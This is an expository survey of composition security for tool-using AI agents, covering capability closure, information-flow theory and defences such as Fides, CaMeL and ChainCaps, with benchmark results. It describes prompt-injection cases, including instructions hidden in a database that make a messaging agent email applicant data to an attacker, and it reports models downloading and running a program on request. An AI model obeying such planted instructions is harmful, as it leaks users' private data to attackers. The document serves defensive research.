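*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), a follow-up from the same month, makes the connection to older work explicit by translating the model into Datalog, a rule language for databases. A capability becomes a fact, a rule becomes an if-then statement, and the database computes the closure. Engineers can then use existing methods to update an answer when a rule changes, without starting again, and to trace which starting facts led to a forbidden result, which would help an auditor. However, Spera repeats the claim about coNP-completeness, even though the translation turns the test for a minimal unsafe set into a few fast database queries.

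### What the model leaves out

A closure is only as complete as its rules, so if somebody forgets one, the algorithm may declare a dangerous set safe. In the attack on Copilot Cowork, the missing rule would have been that the three features together let an attacker obtain files. Anyone who could write that rule beforehand would already have understood most of the attack. Spera describes learning the rules from logs of past workflows as an open problem.

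The model also treats capabilities as permanent. In the model, an agent that gains access to a file keeps it forever, even if its login expires after one use. The model doesn't account for the order of actions either. A GitHub update made before a database query can't contain the records from that query, but an agent with both tools has the same closure in either order.

Sets of capabilities also leave out quantities. If two agents may each spend €500 and the company's limit is €800, together they can exceed it, but "can spend money" is the same capability whether one agent has it or both do. The attack that extracted a user's details from Claude one letter at a time would be equally hard to express, because a tool that can leak one letter has the same capability after 50 uses as after one.

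Perhaps the most serious limitation is that the framework can't represent safeguards. Adding a capability can only enlarge a closure, so it can never make an unsafe set safe. A tool that removes confidential figures from a document before an agent sends it would therefore count as harmless at best. The rule that every subset of a safe set is safe would also be false for a real system that depended on such a tool, because removing the tool would make the system unsafe.

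Some of these gaps cause false alarms and others cause missed dangers. The salary workflow illustrates the false alarms. A rule that "read files" and "send email" together produce a forbidden disclosure would block at least as much legitimate work as a ban on using both tools in one session. Narrower capabilities such as "email outsiders" would help, but a host would have to enforce those limits on each call.

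### Joint dependencies in benchmarks

To show that joint preconditions are common, Spera examined 900 recorded workflows from two public benchmarks for agents that use tools. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several earlier capabilities together. The share was 47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench. TaskBench came with dependency labels, but a program inferred the dependencies for ToolBench, and two people checked the results for 50 workflows. Spera planned to repeat the study on two more benchmarks, but the results table lists both as "pending".

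The figure measures how often a capability depends on several others jointly, not how often the result is harmful. Booking a flight in the Paris example needs both a price and a visa check, but that isn't a security problem. Spera acknowledges that the data show no safety incidents. The data do support the choice of model, since rules with single preconditions would misdescribe a large share of these workflows.

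In a second test, a conventional workflow planner started steps before all their preconditions were met in 38.2% of the cases with joint dependencies. The closure-based planner never did, but Spera had already proved that it couldn't, so this result only confirms that the program worked as designed. Starting a step too early is a planning error and may have no effect on safety.

### Dangerous pairs of skills

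Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Safe Skills Collide* that Spera's theorem doesn't predict how often dangerous combinations arise in practice. To find out, they collected 1,520 Agent Skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They scanned each skill for eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and wrote a list of ten forbidden combinations. Their approach is a simpler version of Spera's, because they list the unsafe sets directly and use no rules that lead from one capability to another.

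More than half of the skills (869) contained a forbidden combination on their own. The remaining 651 form 211,575 pairs, and in 22.25% of those pairs the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

Most of these flags were false alarms. The scanner looks for patterns in text and code, so it can flag a skill that only mentions a capability. Wang and colleagues had two language models label a sample of 200 flags, and then had a person check every label. After adjusting for how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of the flags were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. One pair can have several flags, so they put the share of all pairs with a real risk at roughly 4%, or about 8,600 pairs, which is much lower than 22.25%. Checking skills one at a time would have missed all of these pairs.

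Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would use a dangerous combination of skills. In one set of trials, the agent had skills installed that together let it download and run a program, and the prompt directly asked it to do so. The models, which are no longer the newest, responded very differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the download call in all 39 trials and went on to run the program in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

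A control experiment kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. The models complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. They probably had general tools, such as a command shell, that were enough for the task. In Spera's terms, the forbidden capability would already have been in the closure before anyone installed a skill. Checking new skills against each other is of limited use if the check leaves out the tools the agent already has.

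### Estimating joint risks by experiment

*Unsafe Only in Combination*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, uses measurements instead of hand-written rules. Its evaluation protocol, CCL-Bench, uses existing agent-security benchmarks to create matched versions of the same task that differ in which capabilities are present. Comparing the versions shows whether a combination is riskier than its parts would suggest. The paper's main example is the combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

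The joint effect of two capabilities is usually calculated as the attack success rate with both, minus the rate with each one alone, plus the rate with neither. Suppose an attack succeeds in 20% of runs with both capabilities, 2% with either one alone and 1% with neither. The joint effect is then 20 − 2 − 2 + 1, or 17 percentage points. Three capabilities require eight versions of each task, one for every way of including or leaving out each capability, and every further capability doubles the number of versions to test.

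The defence, CAPSPLIT-IB, represents unsafe combinations as hyperedges, as Spera does, but gives each one a weight. When the agent proposes an unsafe tool call, CAPSPLIT-IB looks for the least disruptive change that would repair the call within certain constraints. In the salary workflow, it might remove the recipients outside the company rather than block the email and lose the whole task. A rule that banned the combination would block the email every time.

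The researchers tested CAPSPLIT-IB on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and on tasks held out from a third, AgentDyn. In the main combined result, the attack success rate fell from 27.03% without a defence to 1.18%. The held-out tasks make it less likely that the defence works only on tasks it was built around.

The effect on useful work is harder to judge because the abstract gives no figures for it. The abstract reports a low "ODR", apparently the rate at which a defence interferes with harmless requests, compared with other defences. On tasks where the right action depends on context, it also reports better performance than defences that track data flows. Because both comparisons are with other defences, an agent with CAPSPLIT-IB could still complete noticeably fewer tasks than one with no defence. A system that blocked every call would have an attack success rate of zero, so the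 1.18% rate means little unless we also know how many legitimate tasks the agent finished.

Measured weights also have a gap similar to a missing rule. If no benchmark task includes a combination, the experiments provide no direct estimate of its risk, and attackers have good reason to look for such combinations.

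## Which security properties survive composition

Spera's theorem is about capabilities, but since the 1980s security researchers have asked more broadly whether a system has a security property if every one of its components does. The answer depends largely on whether people can check the property from one run of the system or have to compare several.

### One run or many

A run, or trace, is everything that happens in one execution of a system. "No email leaves before approval" is a property of single runs. Anyone with a complete log of a run can check whether an approval comes before each email, and the system has the property if every possible run passes.

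The requirement "what outsiders see does not depend on the secret" applies to the whole set of possible runs, not each run separately. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty. Suppose a log shows that an agent read the salary spreadsheet and then emailed "The report is ready" to a distribution list. To know whether the email depended on the salaries, we need to know what the agent would have sent if the salaries had been different, and the log doesn't record that.

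*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) points out that removing some of a system's possible runs can break a hyperproperty but not a property of single runs, because each remaining run still satisfies the latter. An update that only makes a system more predictable can therefore create a leak. For example, a system might receive secret messages and publish random ones, so that any published message can occur with any secret. If a programmer changes it to publish a copy of each secret message, every run of the new system was also possible in the old one, but the new system reveals every secret.

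### Guarantees that add up

Guarantees about single runs survive composition if they are unconditional, meaning that they hold whatever the rest of the system does. Suppose a mail server sends messages only with a recorded approval, and a file server opens files only in one folder. If an agent uses both, all its runs satisfy both guarantees, because connecting the servers doesn't let either one do anything new. Both guarantees still hold if somebody adds a third server or replaces the model.

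The system can still violate its policy when every server keeps its guarantee, because the guarantees together may not imply the policy. The mail server's guarantee covers only its own messages. If the agent also has a calendar tool that emails invitations, an unapproved invitation violates the policy that no email leaves before approval, but it breaks neither server's guarantee. The salary workflow has the same problem, because the run that leaks the salaries complies with both its file and email permissions.

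Many guarantees are also conditional. A summariser's developer might promise that its output contains no confidential data as long as its input contains none. Someone must then use assume-guarantee reasoning to show that whatever feeds the summariser meets that condition. Each of Spera's safe sets of capabilities is likewise safe only if the agent gains no others. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes similar failures among an agent's security controls. A permit for an action can be correct on its own and still fail because a neighbouring component drops the permit's assumptions, changes the action, or carries it out after the situation has changed.

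### Two bits that are harmless separately

Hyperproperties can fail even if each component keeps the secret perfectly. Suppose *m* is a secret bit, which is 1 if a company plans layoffs and 0 if it doesn't. Another bit, *k*, comes from a fair coin toss. Component A publishes *k*. Component B publishes *m* combined with *k* by exclusive-or, written *m* ⊕ *k*, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. There are four cases:

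| Secret *m* | A publishes *k* | B publishes *m* ⊕ *k* | Are the two outputs equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

A's output is a coin toss, independent of *m*. B's output is 0 half the time whether *m* is 0 or 1, so no one can learn anything about *m* from it alone either. But anyone who sees both outputs can determine *m*, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

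A reviewer who looked at only one component would find no fault in it. B protects the secret only while *k* stays hidden, and nothing in A suggests that *k* needs hiding. The table also illustrates McLean's point about removing runs. If a programmer replaces the coin with a constant 0, only the two rows with *k* = 0 remain, and B publishes *m* itself.

Real data can combine in a similar way, though less neatly. Suppose an agent reports that ten engineers earn €60,000 on average. One of them leaves, and another agent reports an average of €59,000 for the remaining nine. The totals are €600,000 and €531,000, so if nobody's pay has changed, the two averages together reveal that the engineer who left earned €69,000, which neither reveals alone.

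### Noninterference and restrictiveness

Much of the early research was for military computers that held both secret and unclassified data. Designers worried about Trojan horses, malicious programs that pass secrets to someone without clearance. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a requirement called noninterference. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) explains it by comparing two runs of a system, one with a full sequence of inputs and one with the secret inputs removed. The system has the property if, for every input sequence, both runs produce the same public outputs.

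This definition works only for deterministic systems, whose inputs fix their outputs. Daryl McCullough extended it to systems that make random choices. His version, generalised noninterference, requires that any public behaviour that can occur with one sequence of secret inputs can also occur with every other. In 1987 he showed that connecting two systems that have this property can produce one that lacks it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) cites his 1988 paper on the problem and explains why authorising each action separately does not compose in AI agents.

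Brackin, McCullough and colleagues give a simple example for a closely related property. Two systems each send and receive secret messages. After a stop signal, each publishes whether the total number it has sent and received is "odd" or "even". An observer who sees "odd" learns nothing about the secret inputs, because the same inputs would have produced "even" if the system had sent one more message.

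When the two systems send their secret messages to each other, both count every message that passes between them. If nothing secret arrives from outside, they must publish the same word, so if one publishes "odd" and the other "even", the observer knows that at least one secret message came from outside. This is the exclusive-or example again, with the number of messages between the systems in place of *k*.

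McCullough's alternative was restrictiveness, which McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, presents as a property that survives when people connect systems. Call two states of a system lookalikes if they differ only in secret information. A restrictive system meets three conditions:

1. It accepts any input at any time.
2. If it starts in either of two lookalike states and receives inputs that differ only in their secret part, it ends in lookalike states.
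3. If it can produce an output from one of two lookalike states, it can produce output from the other that looks the same to the public, and it again ends in lookalike states.

The odd-even system that receives the stop signal is not restrictive, because a secret input just before the signal changes the word that follows.

Restrictiveness survives composition because lookalike states of two connected restrictive systems still look alike after the systems exchange messages. If one system can send a message from the first of two lookalike states, the third condition lets it send a message that looks the same from the second state. The first condition ensures that the other system can accept either message, and the second condition ensures that its resulting states still look alike. The same reasoning applies to its reply and to every later message.

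Brackin and colleagues conclude that an unverified program needs no proof of its own if the system lets it receive only data at or below its own security level and send only data at or above that level. A Trojan horse confined in this way couldn't publish any secrets it read.

### Why loops cause trouble

Restrictiveness places strict requirements on each component, so researchers also looked for ways to connect systems that preserve weaker properties. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition if there is no feedback, meaning no loop through which a component's output can affect its own later input. *How and why feedback composition fails* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1996) then showed that feedback between two components is the only connection that can break generalised noninterference.

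McLean's more general account from 1994 covers several security properties and three ways of connecting two systems. The table compares generalised noninterference with separability, which is stricter. Separability requires every secret history to be possible with every public one, as if secret and public work ran on separate machines.

| Connection | How data moves | Generalised noninterference | Separability |
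|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The systems run side by side and exchange nothing | Survives | Survives |
| Cascade | The first system's output becomes the second's input | Survives | Survives |
| Feedback | The second system also sends output back to the first | Can fail | Survives |

The exclusive-or example does not contradict the first row. McLean's product combines every run of one system with every run of the other, but A and B share a coin, so a run of A with *k* = 0 never occurs together with a run of B with *k* = 1. The theorem can therefore fail to apply to two tools that draw on the same hidden data, even if they exchange no messages.

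McLean attributes the result in the last row to feedback removing too many runs. Generalised noninterference requires that for any two runs there is a third, with the secret inputs of one and the public behaviour of the other. In a cascade, the second system only has to accept what the first one sends, but in a loop its reply must also match what the first system received. Fewer runs satisfy both conditions, so the third run may not exist.

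Feedback can create a leak between two systems that leak nothing separately. McLean shows this with an example of McCullough's, in which two systems process secret messages until a cancel signal arrives. A system that holds no message when the signal arrives has a 50% chance of publishing "nothing to cancel". If both systems are fast enough, each one running alone always finishes its messages before the signal, so it publishes the notice half the time whatever the secrets are.

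In a loop, however, the two systems pass a secret message back and forth, and one of them always holds it when the signal arrives. Both systems publish the notice 25% of the time if there is no secret message, and never if there is one. McLean puts the leak at about 0.17 bits per symbol, although the probabilities in the example give a figure closer to 0.16. The leak is small, but a Trojan horse could repeat the process until it had sent a whole document.

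Separability avoids this problem but forbids some harmless behaviour, because it doesn't let public events affect secret ones. A system could not record public requests in a secret audit file, for example, and an agent could not use public benchmarks to write a confidential report on pay. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) proposed a somewhat weaker "perfect security property" that allows public events to affect secret ones, and proved that it also survives composition.

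Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, brings many of these results together. A typical secrecy proof takes a possible run, adds or deletes a secret event, and shows that adjustments to other non-public events can produce another possible run with the same public events. When two components communicate, an adjustment in one may change a message to the other, which then needs adjusting as well. Mantel's main lemma covers four situations:

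- Neither component's adjustments affect the other.
- Only the first component's adjustments affect the second, which can absorb added secret events.
- Only the second component's adjustments affect the first, which can absorb added secret events.
- Adjustments go both ways, and both components meet further conditions on secret events that come just before public ones.

Using this lemma, Mantel found a property that survives any composition but is less strict about each component than restrictiveness is. Another result is that components that never handle secrets, or never take part in anything the public can see, satisfy most of these properties automatically, so developers can concentrate on the components that do both.

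Mantel also describes two conditions, found by Zakinthinos and Lee, under which generalised noninterference survives feedback. Either every feedback path contains at least three components, or something in each loop that involves secrets delays the feedback until after the next public event.

### A weaker property in practical tools

Avoiding feedback is not always enough for a security property to survive composition. Jif, JSFlow and several other tools that check programs for leaks enforce a weaker property called progress-insensitive noninterference. It allows secrets to affect whether a program keeps producing public output, but not what that output is. Allowing this makes programs with loops in their code much easier to check.

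Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, found that the property can fail when two programs run side by side, even if they exchange nothing. One program reads a secret number and publishes 0 if it is even and nothing if it is odd. The other always publishes 1. Each program has the property on its own, because the property treats silence as compatible with any output that might still come.

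When a fair scheduler runs the programs together, each eventually gets its turn. The combined system can then publish 0 followed by 1 if the number is even, but only 1 if it is odd, and it must eventually publish that 1. The combined system lacks the property because it produces a different output where one program alone would have been silent. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove that a stricter version of the property, which also stops secrets from affecting progress, does survive composition, with or without a fair scheduler.

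*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a formal language for agent programs, makes a similar compromise. It uses a form of noninterference that tolerates some leaks through programs that never finish, and limits the size of those leaks according to how likely the programs are to run forever. Anyone combining two such programs would need a separate argument that the combination is secure.

### Feedback inside an agent

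None of the theorems from the 1980s and 1990s is about language models, so applying them to agents is an inference. But many agents clearly contain feedback. *SPA* (2026) describes a design in which the agent's planner alternates between reasoning and using tools, so a tool's output can affect that tool's later inputs.

The model and a tool form a two-component loop, a connection that can break generalised noninterference. Adding more tools doesn't help, because each one also forms a loop with the model. Proving that every component has the property would therefore not prove that the agent has it. A workflow that a developer fixes in advance, with data moving only forward, is more like a cascade, for which the theorems give more favourable results.

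The theorems also assume that each component already has the security property, and a language model generally doesn't. This is probably a bigger obstacle than feedback. A model is useful because what it reads affects what it writes. If its context contains the salary spreadsheet, the salaries may affect the wording of an email, the choice of recipients, or whether the agent sends anything. In Mantel's terms, the model is the component that handles both secrets and public events, so it is the one that most needs a proof that it has the property.

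Generalised noninterference would also be a poor test for a model, because it checks only which outputs are possible, and a useful test has to compare their probabilities. A model that samples its words at random may give a nonzero probability to almost any text. Nearly every email would then be possible whatever the salaries were, so an agent could pass the test while sending the true figures 99% of the time.

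*PACE* (2026) proposes a defence for agents that use tools. It uses a probabilistic form of noninterference as its standard but does not claim to meet it. One difficulty is that a tool description can lead to different behaviour in every context, and no audit of the description can list all of that behaviour. Analysing the tool's code doesn't solve this either, because the code may not show which inputs the agent will choose. McCullough and McLean could reason about every possible run because they had specified their systems completely.

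Restrictiveness also requires every component to accept any input at any time. A tool that refuses calls while it is working on a confidential job reveals that the job exists. A developer could have the tool always return an answer, even if only an error message, but the message and its timing must not depend on the job either.

Unconditional guarantees about single runs survive composition much better. A mail server that refuses unapproved messages does so whatever the model requests, even if the model is following an attacker's instructions. This guarantee doesn't require a specification of the model's behavior, as long as the agent can't forge an approval.

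The rule for unverified programs could carry over too, if the host treats the model as a possible Trojan horse. Once the model had read the salary spreadsheet, the host would let it write only to places cleared for salary data. This is the basic idea behind tracking labels in deployed agents. The proof would then depend on the host, which is ordinary software that people can specify, but the host would have to control every channel through which the model could send data. After the model read the spreadsheet, the host would also block many harmless emails, unless it discarded the model's context or someone approved an exception.

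## Tracking data between tools while a workflow runs

A host that treats the model as a possible Trojan horse must check, before each call, what the model has read and where the call would send it. Several systems now track this while a workflow runs. The simplest put one label on the whole session, while others label each piece of data. Finer labels allow more legitimate work, but someone has to supply them, and a single wrong label can let data leak.

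### One mark for the whole session

*MCP Colors* (Kellogg, 2025) labels tools and other inputs red if they bring in untrusted content, such as search results or a PDF from a sales prospect, and blue if they take critical actions, such as deleting an email or changing a user's permissions. An agent may have red or blue, but not both. Developers can store a tool's colour in MCP's metadata field, and a host could enforce the rule during a session by blocking blue tools once red content has arrived.

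If the tools are coloured correctly, no outside text can trigger a critical action. The rule also takes little work to apply, because a reviewer judges one tool at a time. Kellogg coloured about 200 tools with the help of a spreadsheet and a language model. Reviewing every pair would have taken 19,900 judgements.

The rule doesn't depend on whether data is private, because Kellogg's agents always handle private data. In the salary workflow, `fetch_url` is red and `send_email` is blue, so the host would block the email, but only because the agent had fetched the benchmark page. If the agent skipped that page, the rule would allow it to email the salaries.

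Kellogg gives no test results, but Costa, Köpf and colleagues measured how a similar rule affected task completion in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). They gave an agent one label for its entire conversation, and the label became stricter whenever the agent read something more restricted. The agent completed 93% of a benchmark's Slack tasks without policy checks but 20% with them, even though nobody was attacking it.

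### Labels on each value

The same Microsoft researchers built Fides, which labels each value with whether it is trusted and who may read it. A value derived from several others counts as trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

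These labels would achieve little if the model read everything, because any text it read could influence what it wrote next. Fides therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the model only their names, such as `#read_emails_0`. The model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents. To summarise the emails, it sends the variable to a quarantined model, a separate model call with no access to tools, and gets back another variable. An instruction hidden in an email could spoil the summary, but the model that chooses the tool calls never reads that instruction.

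Sometimes the agent needs a fact from a variable, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The quarantined model can answer with just yes or no. Fides records this restriction in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject free text. If the agent reads the whole variable instead, its context takes on the variable's label, and the policy may block later calls.

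Fides checks a policy before every tool call. One rule allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Another allows a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. The salary email would break the second rule, because some people on the distribution list are not allowed to see the figures.

However, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a policy that lets a message out if it satisfies either rule, on the reasoning that a decision free of untrusted influence is probably what the user wanted. Under this policy, Fides would send the salary email as long as the benchmark page stayed hidden in a variable. The policy is designed to stop attackers, and here the user asked for the email.

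Fides guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Confidential data cannot flow directly into anything an outsider sees, but the outsider may still learn something from the choice and order of the agent's tool calls. The guarantee depends on the labels being right and the tools doing what they should.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table shows how many tasks agents running GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

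| Tasks | No policy checks | One label for the conversation | Fides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In tests with attacks, 152 succeeded against the agent without checks, and none succeeded against either agent with checks once the researchers had discarded cases that the benchmark misjudged. Fides did badly on travel tasks because the policy already let many travel tools work with untrusted data, so hiding that data helped little, and because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

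Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to Fides because, in practice, an agent without these checks asks a person to approve each consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without any approvals. With the model o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3%, the agent with one label 35.5% and Fides 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. It extends Fides by telling the model about the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them.

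Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But if the list also contains a malicious item that the user misses, the endorsement covers that item too.

### A plan written before the data arrives

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further in separating decisions from data. One model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls. If a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, as Fides does.

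For the salary task, the program would read the spreadsheet, fetch the benchmarks, have the quarantined model summarise both and email the result to the list. An instruction hidden in the benchmark page could distort the summary but not add a recipient. In general, untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add a branch, a property security engineers call control-flow integrity.

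Control-flow integrity would not prevent the accidental leak, because the user's own request led to the email. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. To prevent such leaks, the interpreter can check a policy on those tags before each call. *The LLMbda Calculus* models such a planner and proves that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value the system treats as trusted. For example, if the quarantined model extracts an email address from an untrusted message, the address remains untrusted.

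This design reduces flexibility. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that it cannot handle a task whose steps are in untrusted data, such as "do what this email asks". The planning model also has to write code for processing a tool's output before anyone has seen that output. For their tests in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of the output to every tool. In MCP, such an output schema is optional.

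Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate on 112 industrial maintenance and data tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so the restrictions seem to hinder stronger models less.

They also found that CaMeL's guarantee does not hold when agents are combined. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the text as data, so neither obeyed it. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. Each agent followed its own plan correctly, but the third agent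 had treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its plan included an extra email that sent the applicants' details to the attacker.

The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The receiving agent's planning model receives the instructions but not the data, and the interpreter stops a sender from mixing tool results into the instructions. In 949 test cases per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

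GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without any defence, which may only mean that the attacks were too weak for it. Multi-CaMeL also depends on every agent following the protocol, but a client of an opaque A2A agent could not check whether that agent kept the data away from its planner.

### Budgets of permitted sinks

ChainCaps, which Jiang and colleagues built around the salary example, gives every value a budget, the set of sinks it may still reach. Each entry in the budget combines an operation with a scope, such as sending data to one web address or writing files in one folder. Permission for a wide scope includes every narrower scope within it.

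ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither needs changing. For each tool, somebody writes a manifest that states three things:

- the initial budget of any data the tool brings in
- the sinks the tool can use
- the pass-through budget, an upper limit on the budget of the tool's output

When a tool *t* turns inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the proxy calculates the new budget by intersection:

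*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

A tool's output may reach a sink only if the tool's pass-through budget and the budgets of all its inputs permit it. Before a call with side effects, the proxy works out from the arguments which sink the call needs. It then allows the call only if that sink is in the budget of every value that contributed to the arguments.

Anything in a language model's context may affect what it writes, so it is hard to tell which values contributed to a given output. ChainCaps therefore also keeps a context budget, the intersection of the budgets of everything the model has read. Whatever the model writes inherits this budget.

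### The salary email in ChainCaps

Suppose there are three sinks: the user's screen, email to the company's pay team, and email to anyone. The manifest lets data from the spreadsheet go only to the screen and the pay team, while data from public web pages may go to all three. The output of `summarize` may go only to sinks that are allowed for all of its inputs.

| Call | Budget of the data it returns | Context budget afterwards |
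|---|---|---|
| 1. `read_file` | Screen, pay team | Screen, pay team |
| 2. `fetch_url` | Screen, pay team, anyone | Screen, pay team |
| 3. `summarize` | Screen, pay team | Screen, pay team |
| 4. `send_email` to the distribution list | None, because the proxy blocks the call | Screen, pay team |

The wide distribution list is not in the summary's budget, so the proxy blocks call 4 before the email goes out. It would still let the agent show the summary to the user or email it to the pay team. The budget depends on where the data came from, so it still applies after the model has rewritten the figures as a sentence.

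The table lists `fetch_url` only as a source, but the address it requests can carry data out. If the manifest also listed it as a sink, the context budget would block call 2, since the agent has already read the spreadsheet. The agent could avoid the block by fetching the benchmarks first, or the manifest could allow salary data to influence requests to that one website.

The spreadsheet also needs its own budget. In the manifests published with ChainCaps, `read_file` applies the same budget to every file it opens, and that budget only allows the contents to be displayed or written to temporary files. The agent therefore could not email even a harmless file, such as a lunch menu.

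### The non-amplification theorem

Jiang and colleagues prove that composing tools under ChainCaps cannot create new permissions. If ChainCaps allows a call without an explicit exception, every source that contributed to the call's arguments originally had permission to reach the call's sink.

The proof starts with a value fresh from a source, which has that source's initial budget. Each later step can only intersect budgets, which can remove permissions but not add them. The final value's budget is therefore a subset of the initial budget of every source that contributed to it. If the final budget includes the sink, each of those initial budgets must have included it too.

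This guarantee applies to single runs, so it should still hold when somebody connects another server, provided that the new server's manifest is correct and its calls go through the proxy. Spera's model cannot represent such a safeguard.

The theorem does not cover data that becomes more sensitive when combined, such as the two salary averages that together reveal one engineer's pay. If each average may be published, the intersection rule also lets the agent publish both in one text. Preventing this would take a separate rule for the combination.

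When a company needs to release restricted data, ChainCaps accepts a signed token that permits one specific call with data from specific sources. For example, a finance director could approve sending a particular summary to a particular distribution list. The agent cannot forge the token, use it twice or attach it to another message. The director still has to judge whether the summary is fit to send.

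### Tests with five models

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, of which 56 contained attacks and 26 were ordinary work. They ran every task three times with each of five models, with and without ChainCaps.

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
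| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the ordinary tasks. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and the Claude Fable 5 series, may resist more of these attacks unaided, so the rates of 25–68% are a poor guide to current agents. The researchers also chose tasks that focus on dangerous combinations, so the rates do not measure how often ordinary work goes wrong, even in the models they tested. The results with ChainCaps should stay relevant for longer, because the proxy applies the same rule whichever model proposes the call.

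The paper also reports that ChainCaps blocked far more attacks than a simplified model of Fides when the researchers replayed recorded workflows. They did not run Fides itself or PFI, a third system. They modelled one idea from each, a simple sensitivity label for Fides and the isolation of tool calls from each other for PFI. On the GPT-5.1 recordings, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of attacks, the Fides model blocked 16.1% and the PFI model blocked 10.1%.

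The real Fides also has variables, a quarantined model and lists of permitted readers. An agent running it would probably have made different tool calls from those in the recordings. The comparison suggests that a simple label catches fewer leaks than a budget does, but it doesn't show which complete system is better.

### Whether budgets are better than labels

Jiang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for budgets. With *m* kinds of sink, a value may have any of 2ᵐ sets of permissions, so a system that labels each set separately needs 2ᵐ labels. A budget needs only *m* bits, one for each kind of sink. With ten kinds, that means ten bits instead of 1,024 labels.

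However, a label can be a set of permitted sinks. There would still be 1,024 possible labels, but nobody would have to list them, and each would take ten bits to store. Fides already uses such labels for people and combines them by intersection, as ChainCaps does for sinks. The advantage therefore holds only over systems that place all data on a single scale, such as public to secret. Jiang and colleagues accept that richer label systems can express many policies.

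*Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026) reports a later experiment that supports this view. It ran the same tests through ChainCaps and OpenAPPA, which labels data with its permitted audience. The two systems made the same decision on all 488,400 paths from a source to a sink. Each path started from a single source, so the systems might still differ when an agent combines data from several sources.

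### How much depends on the manifests

ChainCaps enforces whatever its manifests state, and their quality mattered a great deal in the tests:

| Who wrote the manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| Authors guided by a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive authors | 27.3% | 50% |

Naive manifests let most attacks through and also blocked half of the legitimate work. The checklist recovered most of the difference, which is encouraging because a checklist takes little effort.

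Karunanithi argues that even 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. An attacker needs only one confidential source whose budget is set too high, and nothing later in the workflow is likely to correct the mistake. If each of *M* budgets is wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one opening is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ. With 60 confidential sources and an error rate of 8%, the manifests block 92% of attacks, but the chance of at least one opening is 99.3%.

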